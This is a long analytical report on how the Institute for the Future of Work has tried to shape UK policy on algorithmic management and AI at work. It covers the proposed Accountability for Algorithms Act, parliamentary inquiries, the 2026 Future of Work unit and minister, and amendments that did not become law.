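# The Institute for the Future of Work's influence on UK policy on AI and employment

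## What IFOW is and what it has asked for

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) is a research charity in London that studies how technology changes jobs and presses government, regulators and employers to manage that change. Its main demand is a legal duty on employers to examine how software would affect workers before using it to help decide who gets hired, which shifts people work or what they earn. Employers would then have to act on what they find.

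Algorithmic management is the use of software to do or support a manager's work, such as allocating shifts, assigning couriers their next delivery or ranking call-centre staff by speed. Atkinson and Collins, two legal scholars, think it puts several rights at risk, including privacy, equality, freedom of association and expression, due process and decent working conditions. They think litigation after the event is too weak a remedy, and want collective bargaining over the technology and a legal duty to assess its effects on human rights before an employer introduces it. Their position is close to IFOW's, and IFOW's *About us* page lists both scholars as research fellows.

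### Origins in a Labour politician's commission

IFOW grew out of the Future of Work Commission, which Tom Watson, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, convened in 2016. Anna Thomas, a former employment barrister, was its head of policy. She announced the new institute in a HuffPost article, *We Have No Time To Lose In Equipping Britain*, where she wrote that she had set up the commission for Watson "to spearhead the debate in Westminster". In a 2020 press release carried by ResponseSource, the institute said it was created as a result of Watson's commission, which reported in December 2017. The law firm Fieldfisher, where the founding trustee Graeme Nuttall was a partner, described IFOW as carrying forward the findings of a commission that Watson "founded and co-chaired". All three accounts come from people inside or close to the institute, but they had little reason to invent a party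 connection for a body that presents itself as independent, so the Labour origin seems secure.

Thomas wanted a permanent body because she thought forecasts of automation had become useless to the people they concerned. Economists were using national data to produce very different estimates of how many jobs were at risk, while call-centre staff in Swansea were already hearing that they might lose theirs. She wanted the body to work in the places most exposed to automation and tell policymakers what it learned before they made decisions. Her co-founders were Sir Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate in economics at the London School of Economics, and Naomi Climer, a former president of the Institution of Engineering and Technology. They incorporated the company on 19 March 2018, and it registered as a charity that November.

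The commission was at first purely Labour, but by May 2020 the institute's *A better future for work* listed the Conservative peer Lord Hodgson, who also chaired IFOW's Founder Circle, as a member. The commission's co-chairs by then were Thomas and the barrister Helen Mountfield, who was an IFOW trustee until 2022 and led the group that designed the institute's best-known proposal.

### People and money

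Thomas remains founding director. Abigail Gilbert, an academic and policy researcher, now runs the institute as co-executive director, and Anne-Marie Imafidon, co-founder of the education enterprise Stemettes, has chaired the trustees since January 2024. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* page lists nine trustees, including Sana Khareghani, a former head of the government's Office for AI. The staff include Oliver Nash, who came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Such connections make officials more likely to hear the institute's views, and make it harder for an outsider to tell where a policy idea started.

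IFOW's income has grown fast from a small base. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* puts it at about £229,000 in the year to August 2020 and £978,000 in the year to August 2024, when, according to Open Charities, the institute had eight employees. In its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2023) the institute broke down the £880,061 it received in the year to August 2023:

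| Source of income | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nuffield Foundation | £717,702 | Research on automation, work and welfare |
| Trust for London | £55,000 | Policy projects and pilots in London's retail and transport sectors |
| Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust | £47,936 | Developing new legal duties on companies that use AI and algorithms at work |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | £19,926 | A toolkit and guidance for unions and employers on auditing AI systems |
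| All-party parliamentary group income | £16,500 | None given |
| Other grants | £16,874 | None given |
| Open Society Foundation | £6,123 | Developing four themes of work |

One foundation provided more than four-fifths of the money, mostly for the Pissarides Review, a three-year study of technology, work and wellbeing. The smaller grants are more directly relevant to lobbying. The Rowntree trust paid for work on the kind of legal duty IFOW was proposing. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, paid for guidance on a subject it regulates.

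Trust for London's *What we fund* page lists a newer grant to IFOW of £150,000 for 2025–2028 "to influence policy" so that more London workers have a voice on technology and AI. The grant supports bringing workers and policymakers together, writing guidance on workers' existing rights, and testing ways to involve workers when firms assess new systems. Spread evenly, it comes to £50,000 a year, about 5 per cent of IFOW's latest reported income and slightly less than the same trust gave in 2022–23. This funding is legitimate, since IFOW's charitable objects include advocacy, and the institute says it keeps its political contacts balanced across parties. But because IFOW raises money to influence policy, it has a reason to tell its funders that it has done so, and much of the published evidence of its influence comes from IFOW itself.

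### The proposed Accountability for Algorithms Act

In October 2020 the institute published *Mind the Gap*, the final report of an Equality Task Force that Mountfield chaired. The task force observed that people choose what data an algorithm uses, how it processes them and what weight to give the result. Where the data record past inequality, the output tends to reproduce it. The task force identified seven such choices in the design and use of a system, and argued that existing law did not hold anyone properly accountable for them. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination, but its drafters did not have machine learning in mind. No single regulator oversaw the use of these systems at work.

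The institute proposed a new statute, which it summarised in a briefing, *An Accountability for Algorithms Act*. The statute would place duties on organisations that develop or deploy algorithmic systems, and on other "key actors" in the design cycle and supply chain. An employer that bought a system would therefore share responsibility for it with the company that developed it.

A "risk-based contextual threshold" would trigger the duties, and it would depend more on the stakes of a particular use than on the type of technology. The briefing does not list high-risk uses or set a minimum employer size, so ministers would have had to decide both, and the cost to business would depend heavily on their decisions.

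Above the threshold, the organisation would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured check of how an automated system affects people, made before and during its use. It would work like this:

1. Before using the system, the organisation evaluates its likely effects on equality.
2. It makes reasonable adjustments to eliminate unlawful discrimination and to advance equality of opportunity and fair outcomes.
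3. It keeps assessing the system for as long as the system is in use.
4. It discloses a summary of the assessment, including the effects on equality.

The second step carries most of the weight. Without it, an employer could document a harm, file the document and carry on.

IFOW later argued for a broader assessment in a blog post making the case for the Act. It took up three components from David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute: a statutory duty to consult the people affected, transparency, and a single assessment covering human rights and the principles of good work as well as equality. Employers would then have to check whether a system made the job worse for everyone, as well as looking for unequal treatment, which was the main focus of the 2020 text.

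Besides the summary, employers would have to record and report their use of algorithms in decisions at work, including the purposes and outcomes. A right to know would cover the human decisions behind a system as well as its technical design. Trade unions, other collectives and campaigning organisations would gain a group right to make employers explain how their uses of data affected equality. Workers would have a right to "reasonable" involvement in developing and applying the systems.

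A new forum of regulators would enforce the duties, because they span the remits of the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The forum would coordinate joint investigations and test cases. Regulators could demand the full assessment, with its sources and methods, and could suspend an algorithm while they investigated.

### An invented example: software that allocates shifts

UK law already requires a related check, the data protection impact assessment. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must complete one before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for individuals. The organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures to address those risks.

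Suppose a retailer with 400 shop workers buys software to allocate shifts. The program predicts how busy each shop will be and offers hours first to staff with a high "reliability" score, which drops whenever someone turns down a shift offered at short notice. A hundred of the workers, most of them women, care for children or relatives and turn down more of these shifts. Everyone used to average 24 hours a week, but after six months the carers average 18 and the other 300 average 26. The retailer still pays for the same total hours, so its managers may not notice anything wrong.

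| Question | Data protection impact assessment (existing law) | Algorithmic impact assessment (IFOW's proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The retailer; the supplier need only assist | The retailer and the supplier |
| What triggers it? | A likely high risk from processing staff data, which automated scoring for shifts probably creates | A risk threshold judged in context, which a loss of paid hours would probably cross |
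| What do they examine? | The need for the data, proportionality, and risks to individuals | The effect of the score on equality between groups of staff |
| What follows? | Measures to reduce the risks, a review if the risk changes, and consultation with the ICO if a high risk remains | Adjustments to the scoring, then continued assessment of who gets the hours |
| What part do workers play? | The retailer seeks their views "where appropriate" | They have a right to reasonable involvement, and their union can demand an explanation |
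| What becomes public? | Nothing that the law requires | A summary of the assessment |
| Who can stop the software? | The ICO, once satisfied that the retailer has broken data protection law | Regulators, while they are still investigating |

The two checks overlap more than they may appear to in the table. Discrimination is a risk to people's rights, so a conscientious retailer could discover the problem with the scoring through the assessment it must already do. A worker who lost hours could also bring a claim for indirect sex discrimination, but evidence would be hard to get. A carer who asks for her own data will see only her own score and shifts, and the harm shows up only when somebody compares a hundred carers with three hundred colleagues. Under existing law the retailer holds that comparison, if anyone has made it, and need not publish it. The group right and the public summary would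 give it to a union before anyone had to go to a tribunal. Those two provisions would change more for the workers in this example than anything else in the proposal.

### How to tell whether a proposal has had influence

Thomas was one of three independent advisers to a review of algorithmic bias by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. Within weeks of the task force's report, she found that the reviewers had recommended further guidance but not new legislation, which was IFOW's central proposal. Writing for IFOW, Thomas supported their findings but said they should have told the government that legislation was needed.

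Outsiders easily confuse Parliament's select committees with its all-party parliamentary groups. A select committee is an official body of MPs or peers that can call for witnesses and papers, and the government is expected to reply to its recommendations, normally within two months. An all-party parliamentary group is an informal association of MPs and peers with no official powers, and an outside organisation often runs it. In *The New Frontier* (2021), the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work made an Accountability for Algorithms Act its first recommendation. IFOW is that group's secretariat and research partner, as the institute's *People-centred technology* page states, so the recommendation is weak evidence that anyone outside IFOW's circle had been persuaded.

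A proposal can get as far as any of five stages, each of which leaves its own trace in the public record:

1. **Heard:** its authors give evidence or meet officials.
2. **Quoted:** a parliamentary or government document cites them.
3. **Recommended:** a select committee asks the government to adopt the idea.
4. **Acted on:** the government issues guidance, opens a consultation or commits itself to a policy.
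5. **Made law:** Parliament passes a duty that people can enforce.

IFOW was not alone in proposing algorithmic impact assessments. In the United States, *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) was already comparing current and proposed schemes for them. In *An Accountability for Algorithms Act*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker summarised IFOW's plan and noted that it arrived as the European Union was adopting its own proposals to regulate AI. So if a British minister takes up impact assessments, that alone does not show that IFOW persuaded the minister. Stronger evidence would be wording that only IFOW had used, a citation of its work when the decision was made, or credit from an official with no tie to the institute.

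## The case that IFOW has shaped policy

In 2021 a cross-party group of MPs and peers backed IFOW's Accountability for Algorithms Act. In 2023 a select committee asked the government to make employers assess the effects of new technology at work. The ICO part-funded IFOW's guidance on these assessments, and the government's website describes it. By the end of July 2026 ministers had set up a unit with almost the same name that an IFOW-hosted review had proposed, invited an IFOW director onto its expert panel and created a Minister for the Future of Work. The Mayor of London had also accepted every recommendation from a taskforce whose research IFOW led. The list is impressive for such a small organisation, but IFOW's part varies a lot from item to item.

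### The parliamentary group

IFOW was involved in almost every part of *The New Frontier*. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work opened its inquiry in May 2021 in response to public concern about surveillance at work and to an IFOW report, *The Amazonian Era*. IFOW helped to research and write the group's findings. Three of the ten witnesses had close ties to the institute: Abigail Gilbert was its head of research, Anne-Marie Imafidon was a trustee, and Helen Mountfield had chaired the task force that first proposed the Act. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, one of IFOW's funders, supported the inquiry. The group made the Act its first recommendation, but this was largely IFOW endorsing its own proposal. The recommendation also does not count as the third stage of uptake, which requires a select committee.

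More impressively, David Davis, a Conservative former cabinet minister and one of the group's three chairs, had already supported the proposals in The Times in October 2020, as SCL's *Please! Save us from your mutant algorithms! An Accountability for Algorithms Act?* (2020) noted. An institute with Labour roots had therefore won over a senior Conservative a year before the group reported.

The other is the evidence of Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the government. She told the inquiry that companies should have to look for harms and remedy them early. That is close to IFOW's position, but she described it as "the thinking in the UK", which suggests the idea was already in general circulation.

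### The 2022–23 select committee inquiry

The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) Committee is a fairer test of IFOW's influence, because IFOW did not run it. The committee investigated the whole labour market after the pandemic. It received more than 100 written submissions and held five evidence sessions, and Anna Thomas appeared at the one on technology, on 15 November 2022.

In the transcript, the BEIS Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2022), Thomas's case went well beyond hiring. IFOW had reviewed the tools that firms use to audit recruitment software and found that the tools rarely defined fairness, relied on American assumptions and generally could not fix the problems they uncovered. Thomas wanted any audit to be part of a wider examination of a system's effects. She also asked for an overarching framework of accountability that would apply before harm occurred,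 since data protection law covers only part of what software does to people at work and workers, she said, "are not only data subjects."

The other witnesses were asking for similar things:

- Laurence Turner of the GMB union supported a statutory right to consultation. He thought a routine software update should not trigger it, and that the right would probably achieve little unless unions also had access to workplaces.
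- Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, wanted an overarching framework too. She made the point first, and Thomas endorsed it.
- Tania Bowers, speaking for recruitment companies, said her members needed a general framework so that they could use the tools with confidence.

Earlier that day the committee had heard from Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union. Computer Weekly's *AI adopted without due consideration for workers, MPs told* reported the session as a warning that employment law was no longer fit for purpose. Carnegie UK, a charity that had been planning a joint paper with IFOW in 2021, wrote to the committee after hearing Amazon's evidence. It asked what risk assessments had been done on warehouse software and staff monitoring, and whether the software had passed testing under health and safety law. Carnegie UK was therefore raising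 prior assessment with the committee on a second legal basis.

The BEIS Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (April 2023) recommended two new legal requirements. The first would make businesses conduct impact assessments of new technology in the workplace. The second would give workers a right to be consulted, and to be notified in plain English, when technology was going to monitor them or significantly change their work. These recommendations are the third stage of uptake, and the furthest that anything resembling IFOW's central proposal has clearly got in Parliament.

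The committee did not say where it got the idea. Just before making the recommendation, it cited a 2021 manifesto on AI by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), and the parliamentary group that IFOW supports had credited the TUC with the demand for consultation over high-risk systems. The committee quoted Thomas twenty paragraphs later, on the link between good work and productivity. It recorded that "a number of submissions" supported the Accountability for Algorithms Act, and a footnote gives two examples, one of them IFOW's own. The committee did not endorse the Act, but drew the evidence to the attention of the Science and Technology Committee, which was holding an inquiry into AI. When it proposed a taskforce on technology at work, it wanted the TUC and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to join the enforcement bodies, and it did not mention IFOW.

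Amazon probably hardened the committee's view as much as any campaigner did. The company's representative told MPs that a worker with three productivity flags could be fired. Amazon later wrote to say that this was not fully correct, and other organisations challenged more of its evidence. The committee wrote back to complain about the discrepancies.

The committee's version of an impact assessment is also weaker than IFOW's. Its wording would require an employer to understand how its software affected staff, but not to change the software or publish a summary. The retailer in the invented example could keep using the same software even after finding that its carers were losing hours.

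IFOW's web page *BEIS Committee Report* presents the recommendation as proof that the committee "agreed" with the institute about impact assessments. That is defensible, since the MPs had IFOW's submission and the parliamentary group's report and reached a similar conclusion. The page also claims that the committee "affirmed" IFOW's evidence, citing a passage about the enormous potential of technology to raise productivity and wages. That passage could have come from almost any witness, including the technology companies. Thomas had accepted that the potential existed, but her point was that workers were not yet seeing the benefits.

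The government had already chosen another course in its White Paper of March 2023, which set out five principles for AI that existing regulators would apply, at first without any new statutory duty. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market Debate* (2023) records that, five days after the committee's report was published, the Labour MP Justin Madders complained that the White Paper had failed to address AI's role in the workplace. The Business and Trade Committee, the BEIS Committee's successor, published the government's formal reply on 20 July 2023 in a special report, *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2023). No duty on employers followed, so the recommendation stopped at the third stage.

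Thomas has also given evidence on AI and surveillance to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights at Work* inquiry, which shows that committees consider her worth hearing.

### The ICO and the voluntary assessment

IFOW did not wait for legislation. In March 2023 it published the Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment, voluntary guidance for employers, with a grant from the ICO. Gilbert and Thomas were two of its four authors. It covers systems that make or inform decisions about who gets work, on what terms, and how managers evaluate or discipline them. A description on GOV.UK, IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, explains what an employer should do:

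1. Choose the people who will answer for the system inside the organisation. They can form a body to oversee its effects on staff.
2. Question the supplier before buying, and record the answers. An employer that builds its own system records its design choices instead.
3. Use those records to decide whether the system warrants a full assessment.
4. If it does, involve the workers and their representatives, and assess the risks before the system goes live. The employer can use IFOW's Good Work Charter, which lists ten aspects of a good job, including fair pay, dignity and autonomy.
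5. Obtain a technical audit, written clearly enough for workers to scrutinise.
6. Document the steps taken to reduce each risk.
7. Keep monitoring the system in use, ideally through a permanent workplace forum where managers and staff can challenge results and redesign the system if necessary.

The forum is the most ambitious part of the process. In the shift-allocation example, it could let the carers raise their lost hours while managers still had time to change the scoring. But no law requires employers to follow the process, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

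IFOW acknowledges that the guidance does not explain how to choose a competent technical auditor, and that an employer can learn only as much about a purchased system as the supplier will disclose. IFOW hopes that responsible employers will change this by asking for more disclosure when they buy. A few large customers might manage that, but a small firm buying a standard product has little bargaining power.

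At the launch, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) hoped that regulators, government and industry leaders would adopt the guidance. There is little sign that employers have done so. Neither the GOV.UK description nor the launch page, IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023), names an organisation that has completed an assessment. The two endorsements on the launch page both come from academic researchers. One, David Leslie, called the publication "a major policy breakthrough", but IFOW had built part of its case for the Act on his work, so his praise is weak evidence of the guidance's influence.

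The GOV.UK listing is part of a collection of AI assurance techniques that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation assembled. IFOW wrote the text, which is labelled "Case study from IFOW", and uses it to argue that the guidance fits the government's White Paper. The listing may help employers find the guidance, but it does not commit the government to anything.

The ICO grant is better evidence, because a regulator chose to spend money on the work. But the sum was small, and paying for someone else's guidance is different from adopting it. The ICO has its own guidance on monitoring workers. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, employers must show that monitoring is necessary, that less intrusive methods would not work and that they have been open with staff. These are ordinary principles of data protection, and the ICO could have arrived at them without IFOW's help. The grant shows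 that IFOW was more than heard, but it does not meet the standard for the fourth stage.

Other regulators have shown interest in algorithmic impact assessments. IFOW's *Is it time for a UK Accountability for Algorithms Act?* drew attention to two discussion papers on algorithms from the regulators of competition, finance, data protection and communications, which work together on digital matters. The regulators wrote of a need to support the development of these assessments. This shows the idea gaining ground among officials, but IFOW was only commenting on the papers from outside. It had a closer documented role in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's review of algorithmic bias, where it sat on the steering group and shared its task force's findings directly, but that review declined to recommend legislation.

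### The unit and the minister

IFOW's best claim to have changed what government does comes from the Pissarides Review. IFOW initiated the study and hosted it with four university partners, using £1.8 million from the Nuffield Foundation. The final report, in January 2025, argued that automation affected productivity, skills, health and regional inequality at once, so no single department could manage it. It recommended a dedicated unit at the centre of government and a dedicated minister. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, gave the keynote speech at the launch.

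In January 2026 Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, announced the AI and the Future of Work Unit. Six months later Andy Burnham became prime minister and reorganised several departments. On 21 July 2026 Kate Dearden became Minister of State with the title Minister for the Future of Work. Others had called for something of this kind before the Review. In 2023 the BEIS Committee complained that responsibility for the labour market was scattered across Whitehall, and gave the government three options to consider.

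| | BEIS Committee, April 2023 | Pissarides Review, January 2025 | What the government did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central body | A Ministry of Labour, or a Cabinet committee on labour | A Future of Work Unit at the centre of government | A cross-government AI and the Future of Work Unit |
| Its purpose | To bring together labour market policy from different departments | To integrate policy on AI, industry, employment, skills, wellbeing and devolution, and to build better evidence | To research and monitor AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and advise on when new policies are needed |
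| Minister | A Minister of State for Labour in the Cabinet Office | A dedicated minister for the future of work | A Minister for the Future of Work in the business department, who also has other duties |

The unit resembles the Review's proposal more closely than the committee's, and it appeared within about a year. The names are almost the same, although "future of work" is a common phrase that the BEIS Committee had used in the title of a 2019 report. According to IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026), senior officials in the science department invited the institute to help them while the work was under way, through expert roundtables that the two hosted together. IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026) reported that Gilbert, who had directed the Review's programme, would sit on the unit's expert panel. Both accounts are IFOW's, but the institute is unlikely to have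 invented an appointment that officials could easily deny. Its involvement suggests that someone in government valued the Review team's knowledge.

The government's explanation for the unit does not mention IFOW. Its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, says that the unit exists partly because the evidence on AI and jobs is too thin to guide policy. The assessment's 21 footnotes cite bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, McKinsey and the Yale Budget Lab, but not IFOW or the Pissarides Review. This does not rule out influence, since officials were summarising economic research and had no particular reason to record who first suggested a unit, but it does mean that IFOW is the only source for the claim that it influenced the decision.

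The assessment also suggests that the unit's priorities differ from IFOW's. It proposes to track what AI can do, how many firms use it, how tasks and job adverts change, who gains or loses, and what happens to wages and employment. None of its example measures would show whether work has become more intense, whether people have lost control over how they do it or whether they had any say in the technology. Those questions are central to IFOW's idea of good work. The government has adopted a structure very like the Review's, but so far has applied it mainly to labour market economics.

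IFOW was one of quite a few organisations that had been pressing for better coordination for years. The Work and Pensions Committee called for a long-term strategy on the changing world of work, as Youth Employment UK's *Work and Pensions Committee Report* describes. IFOW's parliamentary group backed that call in *The New Frontier* and wanted the Cabinet Office to lead the strategy. *The New Frontier* referred readers to a 2020 IFOW report for Danish and German models, so the institute had been making the argument long before the Review.

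The link to the new minister is looser. IFOW's *July Newsletter* (2026) described the post as one "that we have been building the case for since IFOW was founded". The title is what IFOW wanted, but the job is less dedicated than the Review envisaged. The UK government's *Kate Dearden MP* page lists 13 responsibilities, with "AI and the workforce" last. Several of the others are closely related to it, including industrial relations and labour law enforcement. But Dearden is also responsible for consumer protection, competition policy, product safety, Covid loans and the Post Office, and the public bodies in her brief include the Pubs Code Adjudicator.

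She had her own background in the subject. Before entering Parliament she worked for the Community union, and she gave evidence on flexible working to the same BEIS Committee inquiry as Thomas. She was already a junior business minister when she became Minister for the Future of Work. Two weeks earlier, the Business and Trade Committee had questioned her and two other ministers for its inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The post looks like an existing employment brief with a higher rank and a new name. IFOW may have helped make the name attractive, but no official has said so.

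Both the unit and the post reach the fourth stage because the government has acted. The timing, the roundtables and Gilbert's seat make it likely that IFOW contributed to the unit. The only evidence that it influenced the post is that a new prime minister's decision matched its request, and he made that decision while reorganising much else. Neither the unit nor the post gives workers a right they can enforce against an employer.

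### London

IFOW's role is easiest to see in London, because the Mayor commissioned the work. It led the research for the Mayor's AI and Jobs Taskforce, which reported in July 2026. The researchers found that just over half of London's jobs had high exposure to AI and a strong capacity to adapt. About 600,000 Londoners were in highly exposed roles with little capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative work. Women held two-thirds of those roles, which paid less than the London average. Entry-level jobs were narrowing fastest, above all in finance and law.

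According to the IFOW newsletter, the Mayor accepted all the recommendations and backed them with £30 million. Of this, £18 million is new money for young Londoners' skills, training and routes into work, and £12 million will help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI well. The Mayor also supported three main projects:

- an early-warning system for shifts in the labour market caused by AI
- an "AI at Work Partnership", in which employers would redesign jobs collaboratively instead of simply automating them
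- a "Future Ready Guarantee", which would pair employers with young people to design new career pathways.

This is the fourth stage of uptake, at city level, with a budget about thirty times IFOW's annual income. The newsletter describes the recommendations both as "our" recommendations and as the taskforce's. The taskforce's is more accurate, since other members and partners took part. A mayor who commissions a study of AI and jobs is also likely to be sympathetic to its recommendations. Even so, IFOW produced the research the taskforce relied on, and funding followed within weeks.

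The partnership on redesigning jobs is the closest of the three projects to what IFOW has argued for since 2020, because it makes collaboration part of how employers introduce technology. It will depend on employers choosing to join. The Mayor has no power to change employment law, and so could not have created the legal duty IFOW wants even if persuaded of the case for it.

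## The case that its main demands have not become law

British employers still have no general legal duty to assess how an algorithm will affect their workers before they use it. Since IFOW proposed that duty in 2020, Parliament has had a chance to create it in three bills. One did not become law. Labour passed the other two without the duty, although it had argued for such a duty in opposition.

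### Amendment 104A

The first chance to make these demands law was the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, with which the Conservative government hoped to loosen the rules on personal data. According to Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting)*, Anna Thomas gave evidence to the MPs examining it and asked for a separate obligation to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, and for a duty to tell workers in advance how and why an employer was using AI.

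IFOW also helped Labour draft amendments. *Digital Information Principles at Work* describes how the institute wrote ten principles with Labour's shadow culture and digital team. The frontbencher Stephanie Peacock then proposed adding them to the bill. Under the principles, employers would assess the impact of algorithmic systems in advance and consult workers before and during their use. The amendment would only have required ministers to "have regard" to the principles when making regulations on automated decisions. The minister, Sir John Whittingdale, was sympathetic but replied that the subject also involved human rights, health and safety and employment law. Chi Onwurah, another Labour MP, asked him when the wider legislation would arrive.

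Labour's peers went further. On 25 March 2024 Lord Bassam spoke to Amendment 104A, which would have made an algorithmic impact assessment compulsory wherever an organisation's high-risk use of personal data fed into decisions about work. According to Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024), he gave it five core components:

1. The employer sets up a process for carrying out assessments.
2. It assesses significant impacts on work and employees.
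3. It involves the people affected, including workers and their official representatives.
4. It takes appropriate steps in response, by reducing the harm or adding safeguards.
5. It discloses the metrics and methods it used and the steps it took.

Bassam wanted "high risk" to include any significant effect on pay, access to jobs, contracts, health, training, equal opportunities or the right to organise. He also suggested that employers disclose at least a summary and answer requests for more information. IFOW's 2020 proposal had included both the published summary and the duty to act on the findings. The amendment was narrower in one respect, because it applied to whoever controlled the data, normally the employer, but not to the supplier. IFOW says it was "proud to have supported" the change. IFOW had clearly influenced Labour's front bench, given this support and the joint drafting of the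 principles.

It had not influenced the government, whose minister, Viscount Camrose, said data protection law and the bill's reforms already gave workers sufficient safeguards. He added that existing employment, equality and human rights law ensured that employers informed and consulted staff about developments at work. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked why private firms should not meet something like the transparency standard the government was imposing on its own departments. Camrose said he was not "philosophically averse" to such regulation but doubted it should come soon.

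Two days later, on much the same grounds, he rejected the ten principles, which Baroness Jones of Whitchurch had retabled for Labour. At that sitting Jones also defended the existing data protection impact assessment, which the bill would have weakened. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, had noted that under the bill employers would have to summarise the purposes of their data processing instead of describing it systematically, and would no longer have to consider whether it was proportionate. Hansard records Jones telling the committee that IFOW and the TUC saw these assessments as a crucial basis for consulting workers about technology.

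The bill fell without becoming law after Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024. The House of Lords' *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024), dated the same day, shows that peers were still tabling amendments for the bill's next stage. Amendment 104A fell with the bill. So did the plan to weaken the existing assessment, which Labour did not revive. IFOW wanted the plan dropped, but it was one of several objectors, and the election probably did more to stop it than any of them.

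### What Labour did with its own bills

Jones became a minister and took Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, through the Lords. She was well placed to bring back the assessment her party had proposed months earlier, but the government did not include it. An amendment in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) would have added special considerations for automated decisions that could significantly affect workers or the quality of their work, but the Act has no such provision.

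The 2025 Act moved the law on automated decisions away from what IFOW wanted. Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation used to prohibit organisations from leaving a decision entirely to software if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, unless an exemption applied. Organisations may now automate such decisions if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them make representations, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits apply where an organisation uses sensitive data, such as health records.

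The Conservatives had proposed much the same change in 2024, when Bassam said it could be described as "watering down or shifting the goalposts". Kidron objected that safeguards "do not constitute a right". According to Holmes, a Conservative peer who follows technology policy closely, Clement-Jones said Labour's later version "won't wash".

The safeguards could still help some people. In the invented retailer example, carers lost a quarter of their hours after software began allocating shifts. If no manager meaningfully reviewed the rota, and the loss counted as significant, a carer could demand an explanation and ask for a person to review the decision. But she could contest only her own rota, after the event, and could not see the wider pattern. If a manager had properly reviewed the software's suggestions, these safeguards would not apply.

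The Employment Rights Bill was a more natural place for the duty IFOW proposed. On 5 June 2025 Clement-Jones moved three amendments on AI at work (Hansard, *Employment Rights Bill*, 2025). Lord Sharpe, for the Conservatives, summarised them as a statutory definition of an AI system, a compulsory "workplace AI risk and impact assessment", and a duty to consult before deployment. IFOW reproduces Clement-Jones's speech on its website as a case study.

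He tried again in July with a single amendment, 111ZA. Under the text in the House of Lords' *Employment Rights Bill*, employers would have had to carry out the assessment before developing or introducing any AI system that might significantly affect employment rights or conditions. The relevant effects included recruitment, pay, contract terms and "work access or allocation", so the amendment would plainly have covered the retailer's software. Employers would have had to document their metrics and methods, as in Amendment 104A. According to Hansard, they would also have had to review each assessment at least once a year, and sooner if the system changed substantially or unforeseen risks emerged. The Fair Work Agency, the new labour enforcement body, would have issued guidance within six months.

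The proposal now had a Liberal Democrat sponsor and a Conservative supporter, but the party that had championed it was in power and did not adopt it. Holmes backed Clement-Jones in *Amendment 111ZA* and described the government as preferring to deal with AI one domain at a time rather than through a general law. That is a reasonable argument against a general AI act, but a poor one against putting a rule about AI at work into an employment bill. The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law without such a rule.

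### Who wrote the surveillance promise?

Labour made one specific promise about technology at work in the Plan to Make Work Pay, its programme of employment reform. It said that introducing surveillance technologies should be subject to consultation and negotiation, "with a view to agreement" with trade unions, or with elected staff representatives where there was no union. The Employment Rights Bill was already dealing with union rights and could have included this promise, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* lists it as "Not part of the ERA" (the Employment Rights Act).

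IFOW had enough access to Labour to have suggested the promise on surveillance. In 2023 it was writing principles on technology at work with Labour's front bench, and one of them called for "meaningful consultation". But the wording of the promise sounds more like the unions. IFOW's principles covered algorithmic systems in general and did not mention negotiation or agreement, whereas the promise is about surveillance and borrows the language of collective redundancies, where employers must already consult "with a view to reaching agreement". IFOW's own parliamentary group had credited the TUC with the demand for consultation, and Labour would have known through its long-standing ties to the unions that they wanted to negotiate. The government has not credited anyone with the idea, but the unions are the likelier source, though IFOW may have helped to make Labour receptive.

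Ministers have become less definite about giving workers a say over workplace technology. In September 2025 Lord Leong, in the Department for Business and Trade's *Employment* (2025), said the government had "committed" to making monitoring technologies subject to consultation and negotiation. In June 2026 an MP asked whether employees would get new rights to shape how employers deploy AI. Kate Dearden, replying in the Department for Business and Trade's *Conditions of Employment* (2026), promised a public consultation but no new right.

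Dearden repeated this position to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July. Justin Madders, her predecessor as employment rights minister, asked whether the government planned to legislate on the use of algorithms to set pay. She said it first had to gather evidence on how employers used these tools and how well they applied existing law. The government opened the promised consultation that day.

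### The 2026 consultation

The UK government quotes the surveillance promise in the foreword to *Make Work Pay* (2026), then asks whether any intervention is needed. Every page is marked "not government policy". Officials wrote that if the evidence does not reveal a clear problem, "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome". They also replaced "surveillance" with the milder-sounding "workplace monitoring technologies", defined broadly as digital tools used to collect, track, analyse or make decisions on information about workers. The definition includes algorithmic management and simple tools that use no AI, so it would cover the retailer's software.

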